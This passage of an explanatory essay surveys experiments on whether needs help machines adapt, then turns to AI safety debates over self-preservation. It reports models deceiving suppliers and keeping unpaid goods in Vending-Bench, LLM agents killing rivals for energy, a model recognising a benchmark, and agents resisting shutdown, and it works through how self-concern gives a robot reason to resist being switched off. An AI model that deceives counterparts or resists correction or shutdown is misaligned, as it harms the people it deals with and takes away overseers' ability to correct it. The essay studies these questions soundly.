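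He then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened while the robots were evolving. The robots could no longer find the lights, and in most cases this pushed their neurons out of range, so their connections started to change. After "long periods of maladaptation", the robots found lights again. They also eventually adapted to large changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

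The recovery depends on a link between the robot's task and the state of its neurons. Evolution had favoured robots whose neurons were in range while they approached a light, so connections that brought the neurons back into range were also likely to steer the robot well. This link isn't guaranteed. If a robot's neurons stayed in range while it drove in circles, its connections would never change, much as the sleeper's copy does nothing when the processor overheats but its simulated bedroom is comfortable. Later robots recovered much better from unfamiliar disruptions when evolution had also selected for neurons that left the range whenever the robot failed at the task.

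Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010), in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, swapped the sensors of a robot with only three neurons back and forth every 250 seconds. After the first swap, the robot mostly turned on the spot. It improved steadily over the next 10,000 seconds, which included about 20 periods with swapped sensors, and it never lost its ability to find lights with normal vision. By the end, it could switch between the two arrangements without any neuron leaving its range.

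This robot's evolution had prepared it for the change. Santos and colleagues wanted a robot that would adapt during its life, so they gave each robot more points for doing badly with swapped sensors in the first half of its life and for doing well with them in the second half. Di Paolo's result is more impressive in this respect, since his robots recovered from a change that was new to them.

It is less clear that either kind of robot needed anything. If a neuron stays out of range, its connections keep changing, but the robot doesn't break down or die. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) accept that such work is "still far from achieving or even modelling autonomy" of the kind living things have, since the robots don't produce themselves. But they think this sort of robotics may be the surest route to real autonomy.

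The set range may not be essential either. *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses* describes robots whose connections changed as the robots moved around, following evolved rules. In environments different from those they had evolved in, these robots solved their task much faster and better than robots with fixed connections.

### A network that feeds on digits

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to make a need matter more directly by building a neural network that classifies images and whose ability to learn depends on what it classifies. They compare it to someone who has to tell coffee from beer and also drink one or the other now and then to stay suitably alert.

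The network classified handwritten digits. After each image, it adjusted its connections by an amount that depended on its learning rate. A network with a low rate learns slowly, while one with a high rate learns quickly but may overwrite what it already knows. The digits 5 to 9 could raise the network's rate, and the digits 0 to 4 could lower it. With the example settings that Man and colleagues give, the rate starts at 0.005 and the network considers changing it once every 100 images:

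1. The network classifies the current image, for example as an 8.
2. Because an 8 raises the rate, the network considers a rate of 0.0055.
3. It simulates training itself at that rate on the last 100 images, whose correct labels it has stored, and measures how many it then classifies correctly. It does the same at its current rate of 0.005.
4. If the new rate gives better accuracy, the network "ingests" the digit and adopts that rate. Otherwise it rejects the digit and keeps the old one.

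To test whether the network could adapt, Man and colleagues repeatedly picked two digits at random and swapped their labels, so that every picture of a 0, for instance, now counted as a 9. They compared the network with one whose rate never changed and one whose rate drifted at random, and ran each network 20 times.

When the labels never changed, the fixed-rate network was the most accurate, and the needful network was only slightly worse. This held up to about 10 swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500 swaps per epoch, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, or one right answer in ten, while the needful network kept improving. The results were similar with pictures of clothing instead of digits.

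The fixed-rate network failed because it had so little time to relearn. At 500 swaps per epoch, the labels changed every 100 images, so the network saw only about ten examples of each affected digit before the next swap. Each swap would make a previously perfect network wrong about a fifth of the images. At a learning rate of 0.005, the network relearned too slowly and its errors accumulated. The needful network raised its rate until it was learning fast enough.

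When Man and colleagues alternated calm and stormy periods, the needful network had the best average accuracy, but it kept its high learning rate after the storms passed. This may explain its relatively poor accuracy in later calm periods.

### Would tossing a coin have worked as well?

Man and colleagues attribute the network's success to its having "skin in the game". Their comparisons don't establish this, because the needful network could also try out a learning rate on 100 correctly labelled examples before adopting it, and neither of the other networks could. The wandering network's rate also changed, but without this test, and its results varied wildly from run to run. The test could account for the entire difference between these two networks.

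The experiment lacks a comparison with a network that has no needs but runs the same test. Every 100 images, this network could pick a higher or lower rate to consider, at random with equal odds, and then test it on its stored examples in the same way. If it adapted as well as the network with needs, the digits' effects on the network would have contributed nothing to the adaptation.

The pseudocode that Man and colleagues published gives good reason to expect this result. In it, a digit's effect depends on how the network classifies it, not on which digit it is. If the network classifies a 3 as an 8 and ingests it, the rate goes up as predicted, so there is no penalty for the mistake. Since five digits raise the rate and five lower it, classifying a digit is not very different from tossing a coin.

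For the network to be vulnerable in the way the paper describes, a misread 3 would have to lower its learning rate to 0.0045 when the network had predicted 0.0055. The network would then have a stake in telling a 3 from an 8. But a learning rate isn't much like a supply of food. An animal is always worse off starving, while a low learning rate is best when the labels are stable. The network also can't starve, because even if it ingested ten low digits in a row and its rate fell from 0.005 to zero, it could start learning again by ingesting the next high digit.

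*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) gives some idea of how a network without such a stake might do. It describes an agent that raises its learning rate when its predictions start to fail. After the agent learned to balance a pole on a cart, the researchers changed how the cart and pole behaved. The agent failed for about five attempts, raised its rate to about 0.0018 and recovered. A version that couldn't adjust its rate failed the test. The researchers call the signal "stress" and describe their approach as homeostatic, but the signal comes from prediction errors, which an ordinary program can measure without being in any danger. The evidence is limited because each test used only five random starting points.

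Man and colleagues also did not compare their network with ADAM, a widely used method that adjusts the size of each learning step using a running record of earlier steps. They argue that this record is inappropriate when the labels keep changing, because it comes from a problem that no longer exists. That is a good reason to expect ADAM to do badly, but it would take a comparison to confirm it.

### Agents that have to eat

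More recent experiments use agents that can starve. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, Yoshida (2025) simulated an agent that can rest or look for food in one of three places. Only one place has food at any time, and the agent gets it on 90% of visits. The food has a 1% chance of moving at each step. The agent loses 0.05 units of energy per step and gains 0.12 when it eats. It dies if its energy gets more than 1 unit above or below the ideal level. Its reward is the reduction in its drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory.

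An agent that searched at random would soon die. It would choose the right place a third of the time, so its average gain per step would be

1/3 × 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.036,

which is less than the 0.05 it loses. Starting from the ideal level, it would last about 70 steps on average. An agent that stays with the food gains 0.108 per step, which is more than enough. To survive for 2,000 steps, the longest the experiment allowed, an agent has to notice when the food has moved and find it again, perhaps 20 times.

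Yoshida compared agents that had the same need but received different inputs. One received only its energy level, and it survived only when the food stayed in one place. Another also received its last action, and it learned to follow the food. This helped because an agent can infer from a rise in energy that it has just eaten, but not where, unless it also has a record of where it looked. The agent did better still with its last four energy readings instead of only the latest one. An agent that received its last reward as a separate input learned most efficiently.

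All these agents needed food equally, so need can't explain why only some survived. The survivors differed from the rest in what they could sense about themselves, as a defender of sensors would predict.

Needs can still help an agent decide how to use its sensors. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) gave an agent four readings of its internal state, three of which concerned needs such as hunger and thirst. The agent could make one reading more accurate only by making the others less so. When all four were right 65% of the time, the agent survived 20% of its trials. When it raised the accuracy of the reading for its most urgent need to 90%, which lowered the others to about 57%, it survived 41%. The agent did worse when it favored the reading for its least urgent need than when it treated all four alike.

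This supports part of what Sahil says about sensitivity, since what mattered most to the agent determined what it sensed most clearly. About half of the benefit disappeared when Grimbly and colleagues let the agent use the sharper reading to perceive but not to plan. But every agent had needs, so the experiment can't show that an agent with needs does better than one without. A robot with a list of tasks could also direct its best sensor at the most urgent task.

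An inaccurate need might even be an advantage. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) compares agents with simulated normal pain to agents with simulated chronic pain. When their surroundings changed, the agents with chronic pain adapted faster, apparently because they were always trying to escape a negative baseline. If chronic pain is a worse guide to damage in these agents, as it often is in people, they adapted faster because they were restless, not because they understood the world better.

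### Seeing that someone else is hungry

One experiment comes close to testing Sahil's claim that sensors transfer information but not care. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents that need energy, but only one can reach food. At each step, that agent either eats or passes food to its partner. In the simplest version, each agent's energy is either high or low.

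Yoshida and Man first gave the agent with the food a perfect sensor for its partner's energy. It could tell when its partner was hungry but rarely passed any food. They then removed the sensor and added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, so the partner's hunger lowered the agent's rewards. The agent now passed food often, but it could not tell when its partner needed it. An agent with both the sensor and the shared drive learned to pass food mainly when its partner's energy was low.

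The first result supports Sahil, because the sensor gave the agent the information but did not make the agent use it. The result is unsurprising, however, because Yoshida and Man point out that eating is always the best choice for an agent that only has to maintain its own energy, so no amount of information about the partner should have changed its behaviour. The second result supports Demski, because a designer supplied the missing motive by adding a term to the reward. It is unclear whether the agent cares about its partner or only about its own discomfort, just as it is unclear whether the kitchen robot cares about its gears or only about its points.

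Yoshida and Man also define a vulnerable agent as one that finds it harder to look after itself as its condition gets worse, which is a stricter definition than most of these experiments require. In their simplest version, low energy doesn't impair the agent. In a more complex one, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and depends on its partner to feed it.

### Recovering without any needs

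For comparison, *Fault Recovery Through Online Adaptation of Boolean Network Robots* (Baldini, Braccini and Roli, 2025) studied simulated robots that had no needs to meet. Each had 24 sensors around its body, connected to a random network of 500 on-off switches that controlled two wheels. To learn, the robot reconnected up to six sensors to different switches and kept the new arrangement if it earned a higher score. One task was to drive quickly without hitting anything, and the other was to approach a light.

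After the robots had learned a task, Baldini and colleagues damaged the connections from some or all of the sensors. The damaged connections went dead, got stuck on one value or sent random signals. The researchers tested 2,500 controllers for each kind and amount of damage, and left out those that had never learned the task.

The robots quickly recovered their ability to avoid obstacles after all three kinds of damage. They recovered their ability to approach the light more slowly, and hardly at all when many sensors sent random signals. Robots that adapted their old controllers generally did better soon after the damage than robots that started from scratch. A task score was therefore enough for the robots to recover in many cases, without hunger, danger or a range for the network to stay within.

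A robot can score well without regaining its connection with the world. Some robots kept avoiding obstacles with all 24 sensors damaged, because they had found a way of moving that suited the shape of the arena. Slowing one wheel even raised the average score. The arena was a circuit, so a robot that always curved did well, and the scoring formula checked whether the motors were on, not how fast they turned. These robots succeeded without tracking the walls, just as one of Yoshida's agents survived when the food stayed in the same place.

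The damage also did not affect the score calculation. Baldini and colleagues broke the connections between the sensors and the controller, but the score still reflected the robot's real distance from the light. They acknowledge that if the sensors themselves had failed, the robot might no longer have been able to measure its own performance.

### Needs or feedback?

The other machines had similar help. Man and colleagues' network had correct labels for its stored images, and Yoshida's agents had accurate readings of their own energy. In Di Paolo's robots, evolution had already tied neural activity to finding lights. In each case, something still distinguished success from failure after the change, and the machine used it to correct itself. A need can provide this kind of feedback, but so can a score or a set of labelled examples. So the evidence so far favours adaptation in general as the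 explanation, and needs are one way to drive it.

A real need might have an advantage that these experiments don't measure. A robot with an empty battery stops no matter what its gauge reads, just as a cell stops without sugar. But a robot that has stopped can't learn from its mistake, so the advantage would mostly appear over many generations, as robots with misleading gauges died out, or in robots that weakened gradually and had time to respond.

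To separate needs from feedback, an experimenter could simulate three groups of robots that have to find a charging mat. All of them would have the same sensors, the same learning program and the same reward for gaining charge:

- In the dependent group, a low battery would blur a robot's camera and slow its learning, and an empty battery would end its life.
- In the independent group, the battery gauge and the reward would work in the same way, but a low battery would have no other effect, and an empty one would simply refill.
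- In the paired group, each robot would have a partner in the dependent group. Its camera would blur and its learning would slow whenever its partner's did, whatever the state of its own battery.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) proposes an agent whose sensors, decision-making and model of the world can all deteriorate, much like the agents in the dependent group. The paired group is needed because slower learning or a blurred camera might happen to help a robot adapt, as a changing learning rate helped Man and colleagues' network.

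Once the robots could find the mat reliably, the experimenter would swap the left and right halves of the camera image and measure how long each group took to find it again. Robots that died would have to count as failures, or the dependent group would look better because its worst members had dropped out. If needs themselves help, the dependent robots should recover faster than both other groups. If feedback is enough, the independent robots should do at least as well, and probably better, since they can see and learn normally while they recover. An enactivist could still object that none of these robots produces itself, but would then have to reject the existing experiments as evidence too.

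The mat is a favourable test of whether needs help, because the dependent robots can't survive without it. The experimenter could also train all three groups to point out cups, which don't affect their batteries, and give each group the same reward. If reference in general depends on having something at stake, the dependent robots should also be better at picking out cups after the camera changes. If they are better only at finding the mat, their needs help them keep track of what they need, and something else must keep the word "cup" referring to cups.

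## What would follow for building safe systems?

If Sahil is right that care requires integration, it is hard to build an AI system that cares about people, and equally hard to build one that cares about the computers it runs on. He therefore expects AI systems to become good at other things before they become good at protecting themselves and seeking power. Demski, who explains this prediction in *What, if not agency?*, says the delay could be months, years or decades.

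Sahil accepts that models already sometimes resist shutdown, but he doesn't expect them to get better at it automatically as their other abilities grow. A system that surpassed people at everything else might know how to defend itself and still produce only "a caricature of self-defense".

Sahil gives a reason in a note to *Questioning Computationalism*. People who fear a self-improving AI usually assume that giving it human values is hard, but that it will easily form a stable idea of what it is and therefore what to protect. Sahil wants them to explain the difference. The challenge is fair, but there is a plausible answer. People disagree about human values and struggle to write them down, while the goal "keep this program running" is short and easy to check. Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades without understanding anything. Sahil could reply that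 the worm's author is the one who cares whether it survives, and that a worm can't adapt its defences as an animal can.

Demski doesn't see why AI should take especially long to become highly capable of preserving itself, since he thinks an uploaded person could learn to look after new hardware fairly easily. He still thinks there may be a period when AI is inventive but poor at defending itself, perhaps for reasons other than Sahil's.

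Sahil has a plan for such a period. He thinks of care as a network. For example, the immune system fights an infection before anyone notices it, the patient takes medicine, and family and doctors help if it gets worse. An AI system is dangerous when it is powerful and indifferent to what this network protects. He wants developers to build tools around the needs of particular people, so that the tools gradually become part of the network, instead of trying to write down human values once and for all. Demski points out that this makes sense only if AI systems don't turn against people in the meantime. The plan might also shorten the period it relies on, because developers who learned how to integrate a machine with people's concerns might learn how to integrate it with its own hardware.

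### Short plans and ruthless ones

A commenter on *What, if not agency?* offered a simpler explanation, that language models accept shutdown because they optimise over short spans. An agent with a goal for the distant future has a reason to stay on until then, but a model that only has to finish its current answer loses nothing if someone switches it off tomorrow. If this explanation is right, models should become less willing to accept shutdown as they pursue longer-term goals, even if nobody integrates them with their hardware.

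Another commenter argued that poor integration wouldn't make a system safe. People avoid pain and death, but not very rationally, since far fewer demand research on ageing than one might expect. The first superintelligent systems might also be visibly badly integrated and still be "ruthless optimizers compared to us".

This objection exposes a gap in Sahil's prediction, which treats self-protection and power-seeking together. His argument concerns a system's relation to its own hardware, so it gives some reason to expect that a system will neglect its servers. But money, access and influence are useful for almost any goal, including one a user assigns. A system could seek them for that goal while neglecting its servers, and could do a lot of damage before the servers failed.

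### A year of selling drinks

One reader asked Demski what would convince Sahil's side that language models can defend themselves. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users campaigned to bring it back, but Sahil could say that it was the users who cared. The reader suspected that he could keep saying this until all the humans were dead. Demski has a similar worry, because an AI system would depend on people in some way until it could replace the whole global economy. Demski suggested that Sahil's view might still lead to a testable prediction about the Vending-Bench 2 benchmark.

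In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model spends a simulated year running a vending machine in San Francisco. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and decides what to stock. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

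These scores are good evidence that models can pursue one goal through thousands of messages. They provide very little evidence about self-concern, because the model's primary goal, as set in its instructions, is to maximise its bank balance. The test does include a kind of death, since a run ends early if the model fails to pay its $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. But avoiding this already serves the goal of a high balance, and the real computers that run the model don't depend on sales of simulated drinks.

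If the money were real, the best models could afford their own computing. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a year with GPT-6 Astra at $810, which its profit would have paid about 18 times over. Models have had less success with real customers. In early December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* listed 15 real businesses conceived and run by AI models. The businesses had made 12 sales in total, and all 15 were losing money. New businesses often lose money at first, so this too is weak evidence about what the models can do.

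The models' conduct in the simulation is more relevant to the objection about ruthless optimisers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Both were pursuing a goal that somebody else had given them, so neither had to care about itself to behave badly.

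However, a model may behave differently when it suspects that the people it deals with aren't real. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and remembered details from a paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap, placed only small orders and came twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs said that its reluctance to take risks was only part of the reason for the low score.

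A test of Sahil's prediction would have to leave survival out of the instructions. An experimenter could ask a model to do routine work on a server whose cooling fan is failing, without mentioning the fan. In half the trials, the model would learn that the server runs a customer's software, and in the other half, that it runs the model itself. Sahil's view implies that the model will look after its own server less well than the customer's. If the explanation about short spans is correct, the model should treat both servers alike, and neglect both when the fan won't fail for another month.

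Developers could spoil this test by training or instructing models not to preserve themselves, since that would also make a model neglect its own server. The experimenter would need a model without such training, or at least without such instructions.

### Agents that run out of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language model agents in a simulation where they could die but had no instructions to survive. The simulation was a grid of 30 by 30 squares with patches of energy. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and it died when it ran out. It could also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

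In one experiment, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and none anywhere else. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. Seven of the eight models always obeyed when the path was safe. When the path led through deadly poison, three of those seven obeyed only a third of the time, while three still always obeyed.

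The published averages are consistent with six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's 83% was probably five attacks in six trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on huge amounts of text gives models survival-oriented habits. That is plausible, because people who want to live wrote the text. But the models differed so much that "survival instinct" seems too strong a name for their shared behavior.

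When the instructions called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. GPT-4o may have been acting as a character in the described situation would. The energy was also only a number in the simulation, so an agent that protected it was like the sleeper's copy adjusting its simulated blankets while the processor overheated. Sahil can therefore accept these results. They still matter for safety, because a model that plays the part of a desperate survivor could hurt people if it controlled something real.

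Several projects have since developed the idea. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents starve when their food runs out, and again receive no advice about survival. *TerraLingua* (2026) adds objects that agents can leave behind for others, so that a culture can outlast its members. *The Energy Society* (2026) is closer to an agent's real needs because generating text uses up the agent's budget, so thinking for longer shortens its life. Smaller models coped unexpectedly well with scarcity. When agents competed, some gave one another self-serving advice. The paper uses "survival" only as an analogy.

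Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, moved the experiment out of the simulation. They gave six agents internet access, long-term memories and a fixed monthly budget. Every call to the language model cost money, and an agent that spent its whole budget counted as dead. The software they built on came with text that discouraged self-preservation, and they removed or reversed that text.

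The first agent, later called sami, woke every five minutes. Overnight, it spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agent set it. When money was short, the agents saved, waited or changed strategy. Within about twelve weeks, an agent had earned income from outside the project for the first time.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to giving the sleeper's copy a thermometer and control of the cooling. The agents could read and act on the budget that paid for their real computing. The experiment is some evidence for Demski's view that a system can learn to look after what it runs on once somebody tells it what that is.

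It isn't strong evidence, because the researchers had organised each agent around its own persistence, and people created accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested. There was no comparison group. Sahil could say, as Demski's reader predicted, that humans did the important work. Outside such projects, researchers have seen current models try to avoid shutdown or replacement in artificial test scenarios. Those cases show the behaviour is possible, but they don't settle whether a model is protecting itself, its task or a character it is playing.

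### Should engineers build self-concern in?

Masumori and colleagues want agents that live for themselves, and others have suggested that such agents might get along better with people. Man and colleagues, who built the needful digit classifier, ask what could go wrong with robots optimised for self-preservation. As a solution, they cite Man and Damasio's 2019 proposal to give machines more feelings. They say a machine that could comprehend others' self-interest as well as its own would have empathy.

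The proposal fits Sahil's belief that knowing and caring belong together. A machine that could be damaged might understand why pain matters. If it had nothing at stake, it might know that people dislike pain only as a fact, like the boiling point of water.

But understanding someone's self-interest doesn't guarantee caring about it. A torturer understands pain, for example. Yoshida and Man's simulated agent could sense its partner's hunger perfectly, but it rarely shared food until they made the partner's hunger lower its own rewards. If designers can add concern for others directly, it isn't clear why the machine also needs concern for itself. A robot that cared only about its owner would still charge its battery, because a flat battery would stop it from helping. Sahil would expect this robot to neglect its battery because it doesn't value the battery for its own sake, but Demski wouldn't.

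Self-concern also gives a robot a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose that, by the robot's own measure, a shutdown would make it 10 points worse off and its owner 15 points better off, and that the robot gives its owner's interests half the weight of its own. The owner's benefit then counts for only 7.5 points, so the robot resists. It would accept the shutdown if that weight were more than two thirds. Even then, it would resist if it wrongly believed its owner had little to gain. Empathy makes a robot consider what is good for its owner, which can conflict with doing what its owner asks.

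A designer could try to make a robot care about its condition without caring whether it continues to exist. Keramati and Gutkin's reward, the reduction in an agent's drive, nearly does this already. With a discount factor γ, the rewards add up to

D(0) − (1 − γ)[D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …],

where D(t) is the drive at step t and is never negative. If all the robot's needs are met now, D(0) is zero, so the total can't be more than zero. A shutdown that ends all further rewards gives exactly zero. The robot therefore has nothing to gain by staying on, although a hungry one would want to recharge first. It resists only if the designer also counts being off as a bad condition.

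This solution has two weaknesses. First, any reward for useful work would give the robot a reason to stay on. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goals give an agent some reason to preserve itself, so leaving out self-concern doesn't remove the conflict. Second, for Jonas and the enactivists, an organism's concern with continuing to exist is what makes anything matter to it. A robot that didn't mind being switched off would be safer, but by their account it would lack the concern that was supposed to make it care about anything.

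### Machines that can be harmed

If someone built a robot that really minded running out of charge and then let its battery run down, they might have wronged it. Needs alone don't seem to be enough to make it possible to wrong something. Enactivists think that things can go well or badly for a bacterium, but hardly anyone feels guilty about killing bacteria. Many philosophers think that a being's moral status depends on whether it can feel, and Man and Damasio propose to give machines feelings.

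Their proposal could therefore produce a machine that is hard to control, and its designers might not be able to tell whether it has feelings. A machine that only behaved as if it had feelings might resist shutdown just as hard as one that had them. The designers could then harm a machine that has feelings or make sacrifices to protect one that has none.

A defender of the proposal might point out that people knowingly create beings that can suffer when they have children or breed animals. Most people think this is permissible if those who do it take responsibility for the result. The comparison is less reassuring for a product, because a company would create it to sell its labour and replace it with a newer model, and parents don't have children for those purposes.

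Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, objects to telling models during training that their welfare matters, which is a milder step than building in needs. According to TechSpot's article *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026), he thinks this will make models very hard to control. A model that had learned that its welfare matters might treat a shutdown or further training as a harm to prevent.

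Whether Suleyman is right depends partly on the dispute between Demski and Sahil. If training shapes what a system pursues, as Demski believes, text about a model's welfare could give the model a new goal. Sahil would expect such text to teach the model how to talk about its welfare without making the model care about it. But a model that merely acts out self-defence can still be hard to control, so Suleyman's worry doesn't require the model to have real feelings.

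One reply is that a company can protect a model's welfare without training the model to insist on it, much as laws protect farm animals that know nothing about them. Another is that models will encounter the idea of model welfare anyway, because people discuss it in their training text. If a developer says nothing, the model is left to draw its own conclusions from science fiction and online arguments. A model that expected fair treatment might also have less reason to resist, although this helps only if it believes what its developers tell it.

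Developers could test Suleyman's claim by training two copies of a model identically, except that one copy's training text would also say that its welfare matters. They could then compare how often each copy accepts correction and shutdown. A third copy, trained on text saying that its welfare matters and that it should still accept shutdown, would show whether a model can learn both.
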